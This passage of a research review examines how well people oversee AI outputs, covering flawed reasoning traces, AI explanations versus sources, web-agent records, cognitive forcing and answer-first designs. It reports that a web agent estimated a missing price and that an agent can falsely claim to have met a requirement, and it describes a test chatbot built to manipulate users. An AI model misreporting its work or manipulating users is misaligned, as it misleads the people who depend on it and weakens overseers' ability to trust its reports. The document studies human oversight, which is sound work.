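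Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human grader. They collected those ratings after the grading was over. They also found the effect mainly among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. Monash Business School's announcement of the study, *AI blind spot*, presents this as one of the study's most striking findings, but Goulas and colleagues warn in the paper that some of the differences between groups are uncertain.

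### Reasoning with something wrong in it

A reasoning trace is the text in which an AI sets out its steps. It gives a reviewer more to examine than a verdict does, though it may not match how the AI actually reached its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people spot flaws in such text. They took sound AI reasoning about everyday moral situations, each shown with a picture, and damaged some of it by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people read one example and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

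| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Sensitivity d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

The d′ values follow from the percentages, with 15.5% as the false alarm rate. People were about half as sensitive to a missing step as to the other two flaws. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice a missing step they need some idea of what the reasoning should have contained. The radiologist who reviewed the brain scan was in this position, because nothing in the AI's explanation pointed her to the edge of the skull.

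Reconstruction might help people notice missing steps, but Park and colleagues did not test that. They found that missing steps were also the hardest flaw for six AI models to detect, and were the most common flaw in reasoning that the models wrote without interference.

People who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the AI about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale), while those who reported a flaw trusted it much less (1.99). A reviewer who overlooks an error therefore has no suspicion that would prompt a second look.

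The AI's wording also affected how often people reported errors. They did so in 50% of cases when it hedged, 47% when its tone was neutral and 41% when it sounded confident. All three percentages are below the roughly 58% rate at which people flagged flawed reasoning, so the percentages probably include sound reasoning too. If so, a confident tone may have made people less likely to report errors in any reasoning, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

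These numbers are limited evidence about professional oversight. Moral verdicts are debatable, and some participants may have reported an error because they disliked the verdict. Also, most people who read an AI's reasoning at work don't have a researcher asking them whether it contains a mistake, and they would probably catch fewer mistakes without that prompt.

A small experiment with mathematics comes closer to comparing review with working the problem out. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 undergraduates judge whether an AI had solved competition problems correctly. Each student saw only the final answer for eight problems, and the reasoning as well for another eight. They judged 83.6% correctly (127 of 152) from the answer alone and 80.9% (123 of 152) with the reasoning.

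When the students saw only the AI's answer, they presumably had to do much of the problem themselves. They did as well as when they could read the AI's reasoning, but four judgments are far too few to favour either approach. The students had also passed a mathematics test to take part, and people who couldn't solve the problems might have needed the reasoning much more. It helped AI models acting as judges, whose accuracy rose from 55% to 85% when they could read it, although they also reached 85% without it if they could think first.

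Zhu and colleagues then used AI judges to compare explanations from seven models. The most accurate models tended to write the least useful explanations for telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In one model, training on which of two answers people preferred also seemed to make hard-to-spot wrong answers even harder to spot. The AI judges agreed only moderately with the students, so people may respond somewhat differently. If people do respond like the AI judges, reviewers will find a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

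### The AI's explanation or the source

Reviewers could often look at the evidence itself instead of an AI's explanation of it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these two kinds of review in an experiment with 162 people, who checked answers that an AI had extracted from news articles about wildlife research, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had only an AI-written explanation of why the answer was right.

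The groups' overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%, but they accepted very different shares of the answers. Each group's accuracy and acceptance rate can be used together to work out how many right and wrong answers it accepted. For every 100 answers, 70 right and 30 wrong, people with the AI's explanation accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly. They must therefore have accepted nearly 69 of the right answers and nearly 18 of the wrong ones, so they caught about 12 of the 30 errors. The same calculation for each group gives the following results:

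| What people could read | Seconds per correct judgment | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

People given the explanation missed more than half of the errors, yet their sensitivity (their ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones) was close to that of the other groups. They had a higher threshold for objecting and hardly ever did. Their overall accuracy was only a little lower because they gained on the correct answers most of what they lost on the wrong ones.

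Telling people to be more suspicious might not have solved the problem. The researchers instructed the explaining model to justify every answer, but it argued against some of the wrong ones anyway, and those may be the errors that people caught. The other wrong answers came with a plausible defence, and with no article to consult, people had no basis for suspecting them. If so, a lower threshold for suspicion would only have produced false alarms, and the d′ of 1.8, which is calculated on the assumption that suspicion varies smoothly, overstates how well this group could tell right answers from wrong ones.

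The instructions probably made matters worse by telling people that "a different AI" would check the answer, when the same model had written both the answers and the explanations. People who believed they were reading an independent second opinion had good reason to rely on it. The harm appeared only in lists and summaries. For simple facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

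Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could click to open two evidence documents, and two-thirds of the participants also saw one of two kinds of written explanation. People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used it.

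Easy access to the evidence may be why the explanations did no measurable harm. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people followed them at most 28% of the time. Here 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants did read less when they had an explanation, opening all the documents a little over half the time, compared with 83% without one. That drop could grow over a long working day, since these participants had only eight claims and up to five minutes for each. They could also call for "more research" without having to do it.

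### Following what an agent did

An AI agent that carries out a task on the web leaves a long record of the pages it visited, the buttons it clicked and the reasons it gave. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies in which Microsoft researchers had people check such records. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first experiment, people gave the agent tasks that included finding out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of the three got the right total. One participant saw that the agent was using an unofficial website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted it anyway.

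In the second study, the researchers summarised finished tasks in three ways. People caught 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on its own tasks, only two of which had wrong results, so differences between the tasks could explain the ranking.

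People who accepted wrong results often wrote that the process looked reasonable, and one added, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." This person had, in effect, reconstructed the agent's plan and found that it matched their own. But reconstructing a sensible plan doesn't help people catch errors in carrying it out, such as copying the wrong number from a page.

The third study compared the ordinary record with an improved version of the list, which linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step. Each person judged four results with each display, and half of the results were wrong. The effects below are in Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations.

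| | Ordinary record | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all results | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With only 12 people, all three estimates are very imprecise. The reported scores imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with either display, and that accuracy was slightly higher with the new display only because people rejected no correct results, compared with two with the old one.

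A plausible cause of the rise in misplaced confidence is that the list made the agent's claims easier to read, including the false ones. The researchers wrote the list by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the list showed a green tick beside that requirement.

Participants could also use a web browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. The researchers suspect that this made results from the two displays more similar. It also means that some reviewers were reconstructing, so the catch rate of 13 in 24 may be higher than reading alone would have produced.

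### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Explanations look unhelpful in many of these experiments, but that may depend on how much work they save the reader. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many earlier studies used explanations that took about as much work to check as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from an AI's list of estimates for each ingredient, because she would have to check every one. When checking takes that much work, people either do the task themselves or accept the AI's answer without checking it.

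In their model, a person can accept the AI's answer with almost no effort, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. To choose, she weighs the effort of each option, usually without realising it, against what she expects to gain from being right.

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who checks carefully would give the right answer 95% of the time, and each right answer pays her 50 cents. She would earn an average of 40 cents per question by accepting every AI answer and 47.5 cents by checking, so checking is worthwhile if the effort bothers her less than losing 7.5 cents would. If a right answer pays only one cent, the gain from checking falls to 0.15 cents, and almost any effort is too much.

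Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five studies with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the AI's path appeared as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. The model predicts this because checking whether a path crosses a wall is quicker than solving a maze that large. People shown the path were also more accurate overall, so they had not merely become more suspicious.

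The form of the explanation mattered as well as its content. When the researchers wrote out the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people did no better than with the suggestion alone. When the researchers turned the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. In the last study, people were willing to give up more of their pay for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

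The maze results are the strongest evidence for review, because people caught more errors with less work. But errors are unusually easy to spot in mazes. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and anyone can recognise a crossed wall. An AI that correctly identifies a calcium deposit on a scan but misses a bleed makes an error with no such visible flaw.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the maze to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, colouring a complicated map with three colours so that no neighbours match can take an enormous search, but checking a finished map only requires looking at each border once.

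To support the claim, they searched 29 tasks from earlier studies for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. This happened in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification. It also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, showing people only the AI's answer and its stated confidence produced the same benefit.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and some of the decisions were close. They classified an experiment with questions about long texts differently from a similar one in which people could question the AI. A fairer test would have people classify the tasks without knowing the results.

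Their examples show why more explanation often doesn't help. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence stating this in a trusted source, a reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the enthusiastic phrases, the reader learns why the AI gave that answer but still has to read the whole review to check it, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

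Even in mazes, an explanation can show that an AI's answer works without showing that it is the best one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that must pick the nearest of three exits and shows a path to the one it picked. The reader can confirm that the path works, but she can't tell whether another exit is closer. They predict that she would need to see the shortest path to each exit. Many real decisions have the same problem. For example, a diagnosis can fit every symptom the AI lists and still be less likely than one the AI didn't mention.

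They also object to counting every accepted error as overreliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%, her best strategy is to accept its answer whenever she is unsure, even though it will occasionally be wrong. This is a fair point about how to judge people, but an organisation that employs her to catch the rare error still has a problem, because she will almost never catch one if she follows that strategy.

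### What the cost-benefit model predicts for reconstruction

Under the model, review is better when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Someone who had to solve a 50-by-50 maze before seeing the AI's path would have to do the whole search, when she could have spotted that the path crosses a wall in a fraction of the time. The same should hold for a completed sudoku or a file that a program can test automatically.

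When checking an AI's answer takes about as much work as solving the problem, an explanation saves little effort, and people are tempted to skip the check. Requiring them to answer first means they can no longer accept the AI's answer without doing any work. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing this way, as increasing the effort needed to simply rely on the AI. Once a radiologist has written down her own finding, she can compare it with the AI's in seconds. The requirement adds little work to a proper check, which would have involved reading the scan anyway.

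The model also implies that people will do the required work with as little effort as they can. A reviewer who has to enter an answer before seeing the AI's can type the first thing that occurs to her, which gives her nothing worth comparing with the AI's answer, and then accept the AI's answer anyway. To prevent this, an employer would have to make the quality of the first answer matter to her, for instance by scoring it.

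Better AI further weakens the incentive to check. If an AI is right 99% of the time and checking raises this to 99.5%, checking an answer worth 50 cents earns the reviewer a quarter of a cent on average. A sensible reviewer would stop checking and would resent having to reconstruct the AI's reasoning. A missed error may do enormous harm, but usually to a patient or a customer, so the reviewer considers that harm only because of her conscience or her employer's rules.

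Effort can't fully explain missed errors, however. Greek teachers left much of an unfair grade in place even when working out the fair one only required counting to five. In Microsoft's third study, people spent about four minutes on the errors they missed, nearly as long as on those they caught. They often checked arithmetic or compared screenshots with the text while the error was in another part of the task. Reconstruction might help such people by directing their attention better, but a model of costs and benefits can't predict whether it would.

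A reviewer who catches an AI's error may also have to find the right answer. Fok and Weld imagine two people who sort images with the help of an AI that is right 10% of the time and whose explanations always reveal whether its answer is correct. The explanations let both people catch every error, but they must then solve the other 90% of cases alone. The person who can solve 80% of those cases gets 82% right overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82), while the person who can solve half of them gets 55%.

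## Experiments that require some thinking before an AI answer is accepted

Cognitive forcing makes an AI's answer harder to accept by adding a small obstacle, such as a delay, a question or an empty box to fill in. Doctors used the idea before AI researchers did, in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs", which are pauses to reconsider a case before settling on a diagnosis. Because an empty box may require a full answer while a delay requires none, experiments that include both can help separate the benefit of reconstruction from the benefit of pausing.

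### Finding the carbohydrates on a plate

Much of the later work builds on *To Trust or to Think*, in which Buçinca and Malaya showed photographs of meals to 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. For each meal, people chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate of rice, chicken and carrots and suggest replacing the carrots, even though the rice would be plainly visible in the photograph.

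Two designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of four replacements. One of these designs also stated the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs gave the same explanation but did not show it immediately. In one, people clicked a button if they wanted to see the suggestion. In another, they gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In the third, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image and waited 30 seconds. A final design had no AI.

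Each person used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation were nearly always wrong too. The share of them who found the right ingredient was 41 percentage points lower than among people who answered the same questions without seeing the suggestion. Requiring people to think before accepting the suggestion more than tripled that share, but the 19-point increase closed less than half of the gap.

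These participants had also made some effort, since Buçinca and Malaya excluded 49 others who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. An employer can't exclude careless overseers so easily.

### The price when the AI was right

Over all the questions, forcing and explanations tied. Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it must have done some harm when the AI was right. The size of the harm follows from the published averages, because a quarter of the questions had a wrong suggestion and three-quarters had a right one:

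Explanations: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 0.72

Forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

No AI: (0.42 − 0.25 × 0.49) / 0.75 ≈ 0.40

When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and 67% with forcing. These figures are estimated from marginal means, averages that a statistical model has adjusted for differences in who used which design. The published averages have standard errors of two or three points, so the five-point gap could be chance.

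If the gap is real, whether forcing helps overall depends on how often the AI errs. In 100 questions with 25 wrong suggestions, forcing would gain almost five right answers and lose almost four. With only five wrong suggestions, it would gain about one right answer and lose nearly five at the same rates. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong suggestion did at least five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. People might behave differently with a better AI, and could easily become less willing to question it.

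### A pause or a piece of work

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, although they required very different amounts of work. People who answered first had to commit to an ingredient, while people who waited could spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else. Buçinca and Malaya expected them to form a guess while they waited, which would make waiting an unwritten form of reconstruction. It is hard to know whether they did. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that researchers have no simple way to measure how much people are thinking during such decisions.

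The comparison is also imprecise, because only about 44 people used each design and each person saw three wrong suggestions. It could therefore have missed a real advantage for answering first. Experiments that vary only whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer are a better test of that design.

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data to make decisions, has written that she finds forcing designs disappointing. She argues that if interrupting people is enough to improve their decisions, researchers were probably wrong to assume that those people were deciding deliberately. Researchers then learn little from the improvement about how to help someone who is already paying attention. She thinks the harder cases are those in which people reason carefully from a mistaken belief. She also warns that researchers may credit a new kind of explanation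 for an improvement that came from the interruption.

A reader of her post went further, arguing that some false claims succeed by appealing to people's wish to be rational, and that telling people to stop and think won't protect them from those claims. A wrong AI answer that comes with a good argument poses the same problem.

Research on police work gives some support to these doubts. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) tested brief prompts that encouraged police professionals to reconstruct events from the evidence or to look for evidence against their theory. The prompts did not directly reduce bias in participants' judgments, but they did make the next investigative steps participants proposed more objective. This could matter to an overseer who can order a further check before deciding.

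The best reply to Hullman is that interruption is harder to achieve than it sounds. One commenter described arriving at work after a 45-minute drive and realising they had paid no attention to any of it. People on autopilot don't interrupt themselves, and plain instructions to be objective did little in the experiments on biased reading of evidence. A design that reliably interrupts people therefore does something they don't do on their own, even if the idea behind it is dull.

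Hullman suggested using a simple interruption as a baseline for more elaborate designs, because it shows how much attention alone can achieve. To show that reconstruction helps, researchers would have to compare people who produce an answer with people who stop for just as long and produce nothing. The 30-second wait comes close to such a baseline, and answering first had no detectable advantage over it.

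### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on tasks that take longer than the few seconds needed to judge a photograph of a meal. In their study, 214 people each reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

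Everyone read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were for use. A control group then only clicked "Proceed". A second group chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in taking it, by picking from a list or typing an answer. A third group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth group did both exercises. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers checked for the planted error. For the two sound plans, feedback counted as accurate if it raised no objection.

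The group that identified assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, followed by the group that did both exercises, the control group and the "what if" group. The assumptions group was significantly less likely to accept flawed work than the "what if" group. But after correction for multiple comparisons, the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group in accuracy or in how often it accepted flawed work.

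The abstract nevertheless says that identifying assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". That wording suggests an improvement over ordinary review, which the experiment did not establish. Overreliance can be lower with one exercise than with another because the first reduces it or because the second increases it, and only a comparison with the control group can distinguish the two.

An adjusted analysis makes the results even harder to interpret because it exactly reverses the original ranking. Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for differences between people and tasks. They estimated accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group that did both exercises, 52% for the control group and 58% for the "what if" group. In this model, people who identified assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45).

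Yet the paper describes the two analyses as consistent. The model also shows higher accuracy on flawed work than on sound work, the opposite of the simple percentages. One possible reason is that the analysis coded accurate feedback as inaccurate and vice versa, in which case the odds ratio would favour assumptions. The significance tests don't resolve this, because the difference from the control group has a p-value of 0.002 in one test and 0.33 in another that corrects for multiple comparisons. Until someone rechecks the data, the adjusted result can't count as evidence for or against the exercise.

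The abstract also reports that people found "what if" questions more helpful. In the main experiment, people rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, and their ratings of the two exercises on their own did not differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people, six preferred identifying assumptions and four preferred the "what if" questions.

The interviews suggest how the exercise might help. One person skimmed a draft and didn't know where to begin checking it. When the exercise sent them back to a step of the plan, they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material. Another said the exercise "helped me understand what the AI's motivation was". This is less reassuring, because understanding why an AI took a step can make the step seem reasonable, as we would expect from the experiments on explaining claims.

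The exercise also required less reconstruction than its name suggests. An AI model had written the assumptions on the list, along with one false option, so people could complete the task by recognising a plausible sentence. They never had to look for an assumption that the list left out. An overseer working without a list might find more assumptions, or might just write down something vague.

### Leaving a step out, or asking a question

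A designer can also leave an explanation incomplete so that people have to finish the reasoning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested such partial explanations in tasks on shortest paths and text correction. They reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, but only compared with no explanation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) summarise the results as showing that complete explanations worked better.

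The tasks probably favoured complete explanations. Someone who can see every step of a proposed route through a graph can add up the distances, much as someone in the maze experiments could see a path cross a wall. Removing steps makes that check harder. Partial explanations might work better where a complete one persuades people without helping them check the answer, but these two studies don't test that.

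Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some people got an AI's explanation of what was wrong with the reasoning, some got the AI's assessment phrased as a question, and others got no help. Suppose the statement was that a city's new buses are unsafe because two of them broke down last week. The AI would either explain that two breakdowns don't establish this, or ask whether two breakdowns are enough to establish it and leave the person to answer.

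People recognised flawed statements better when the AI asked them questions than when it gave explanations or no help. However, the AI's assessments were always correct, so its questions always directed people to the right place, and nobody had to catch an AI error. A mistaken AI could just as easily ask a question that directs attention away from its error, such as whether the bright spot on the brain scan is typical of calcium.

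### Where forcing did not help

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* pointed out in 2023 that nobody had yet studied forcing in psychiatric care. Shrika Vejandla and colleagues have since tested it with 373 people, who made decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies with recommendations from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three forcing designs reduced the influence of the bias.

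Making people think before they accept an AI's answer may do little to help them catch bias, because a single case often doesn't reveal it. Suppose an AI recommends calling the police for a man in crisis, but would have recommended medical help if he had belonged to another group. Thinking hard about this man's behaviour doesn't show an overseer what the AI would have recommended for the other man. An overseer handling one emergency usually can't find the pattern, though an auditor could by comparing hundreds of recommendations.

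Changing the AI's output was more effective in a similar task. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. A biased AI's recommendations made both groups choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of AI attached a descriptive flag to the case instead of recommending an action, decisions remained unbiased. People still had to work out what to do, so the flag left some of the reasoning to them without adding an obstacle to the task.

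Forcing people to think also showed no clear benefit in conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. At one point, it praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. In some groups, a second AI monitored the conversation and warned people through a barking cartoon dog when it detected manipulation.

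| Warning during the conversation | Manipulative suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that the written reply would work best. With 30 people in each group, its result did not differ reliably from either of the others, so writing a reply may have helped a little or hindered people. They suggest that composing a reply may compete with reading the chatbot's message for attention, but they didn't measure attention.

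The warnings changed what people chose but didn't make them better at reporting manipulation. People could flag any message they found manipulative, and 80% never flagged a manipulative one. That may be acceptable for someone choosing a hotel, but if an overseer declines a bad suggestion without reporting it, the system can make the same suggestion to the next person.

### Who benefits and who objects

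Forcing people to stop can't make them think, and people differ in how much they like thinking. Psychologists call the tendency to seek out and enjoy optional mental effort "need for cognition." Buçinca and Malaya measured it with four questions and split their participants at the median score. The table shows how each half did when the AI was wrong.

| | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| High need for cognition: right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
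| Low need for cognition: right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| High need for cognition: right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% |
| Low need for cognition: right ingredient and best replacement | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and Malaya conclude that forcing mainly benefited people with a high need for cognition. Their evidence is mostly in the last two rows, where the gain was statistically significant for the half with a high need for cognition but not for the other half. That doesn't establish that the two gains differ, and both halves started from scores close to zero. The two halves improved almost equally at noticing that the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, which is closer to an overseer's task.

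Other results are mixed. Vejandla and colleagues found forcing particularly ineffective for people with a low need for cognition. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier work in which people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations that came without a recommendation. But Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between people with high and low need for cognition when they used an AI to judge loan applications. Employers would therefore have only weak evidence for using a need-for-cognition questionnaire to select overseers.

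Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that Buçinca's participants disliked being forced to think before accepting an AI's answer. In the same article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that consumers will abandon products that demand mental effort, though professionals in medicine or law may tolerate it.

On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs only slightly worse than the explanation designs. They found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult to work with (2.84 against 2.86). They were also slightly less keen to use them frequently (3.62 against 3.78), though that difference could be chance. The clearest objections came from people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking. They trusted and liked the forcing designs less, perhaps because they resent being told when to think.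 Participants were paid for a session of about 15 minutes, so their ratings are a poor guide to how a radiologist would feel about a 30-second delay on every scan.

One way to limit the annoyance is to interrupt people only when they seem likely to need it. Communications of the ACM describes a system from Buçinca's group at Harvard that uses test questions to gauge how heavily someone relies on the AI, and intervenes more with those who rely on it most. Buçinca and Malaya also suggest using the AI's own uncertainty to decide when to intervene. This method would do little about confident errors, which people most need help catching.

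### Better judgment or more suspicion

Buçinca and Malaya reported results that allow a rough estimate of sensitivity and the threshold for objecting, though they did not calculate either. Anyone who chose an ingredient other than the AI's had in effect rejected its suggestion.

| | Explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 36% | 52% |
| False alarm rate (estimate) | 28% | 33% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.2 | 0.5 |
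| Threshold c | 0.5 | 0.2 |

People seem to have rejected suggestions more readily and also become somewhat better at choosing which to reject, although they remained bad at it. That improvement is small enough to be due to chance. The rejection rates also include careless choices, and people who had to click to see the suggestion may sometimes have disagreed with it without seeing it.

The group without AI helps test whether forcing only made people ignore the AI on a random share of questions, and otherwise left them behaving like people with explanations. If so, they would have had to ignore it about 46% of the time to reach 27% accuracy when it was wrong (0.54 × 8 + 0.46 × 49 ≈ 27). That would have reduced their accuracy when it was right to about 57% (0.54 × 72 + 0.46 × 40), but the estimate from the results is 67%. People therefore seem to have ignored the AI more often when it was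 wrong than when it was right.

Ghosh and colleagues' simple percentages are weak evidence for the same thing. People who identified assumptions accepted flawed work least often and also rejected sound work least often, whereas general suspicion would have led them to reject more of both. But neither difference from the control group was reliable, and the conflicting model makes the result hard to use. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' main measure counted only manipulative suggestions, so the 18-point drop doesn't show whether the warnings also made people less likely to accept good advice.

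In the meal experiment, a pause could easily improve judgment because the overlooked ingredient was in the photograph and people working alone found it about half the time. Many of those who followed the AI could therefore have done better by looking again. A second look helps much less when the person couldn't have found the error anyway.

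## Experiments that change who answers first, the person or the AI

An overseer who records her answer before seeing the AI's can't have copied it, and she can look again wherever the two disagree. But, as in the DocBot example, she won't notice an AI error that she has also made. She may also drop a correct answer because she assumes the AI knows better, or cling to a wrong one because she has already committed to it. In the meal experiment, deciding first and then updating had no detectable advantage over waiting, but experiments designed around the order of answers better show how often each of these happens.

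### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each showed any of 33 possible findings. An AI rated its confidence in each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then revealed the AI's output and could change their answers.

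The eight radiologists almost never revised their answers after seeing the AI's. They changed 70 of 10,560 judgments, equal to about 5% of the number on which they had disagreed with the AI. They would have scored better by deferring to it more often. The AI matched the majority verdict of an expert panel on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for the radiologists who answered first and 91% for those who saw the AI's answers immediately.

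Answering first reduced the AI's influence. When the AI flagged a finding, 65% of the answer-first group's final judgments agreed that it was present, compared with 71% in the other group. The gap came mostly from findings that needed no urgent care. For critical findings, it was only two percentage points, perhaps because radiologists examine those closely whatever the AI shows.

Reducing the AI's influence is useful only if people resist the AI when it is wrong. For findings on which experts usually agree, the answer-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the other group. When the AI was right, the groups were right 94% and 96% of the time, respectively. Because a finding is either present or absent, a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has either caught an error or raised a false alarm. From these rates, sensitivity (d′) is 2.0 for the answer-first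 group and 2.1 for the other. Answering first seems to have made radiologists more willing to disagree with the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. With so few participants, the four-point difference in catch rate could also be due to chance.

Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, so the extra step added no measurable time. But individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six minutes, so a study this small could easily have missed a moderate delay.

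### Mistakes that people share with the AI

An overseer who answers first doesn't have to see the AI's answer every time. In the last of three preregistered experiments in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one condition, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and then answered again. In another, they saw the AI's answer alongside the photographs. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs.

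The published percentages make it possible to work out what would happen to 1,000 pairs under the first arrangement:

| | AI wrong (75 pairs) | AI right (925 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the AI's, so no alert | 19 | 827 |
| Person disagreed, then switched to the AI's answer | 9 | 58 |
| Person disagreed and kept their own answer | 47 | 40 |

People's first answers were right on 883 pairs and their final answers on 932, slightly more than the AI's 925. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and only 16% of the time if it was wrong. Even so, their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the AI's verdict immediately.

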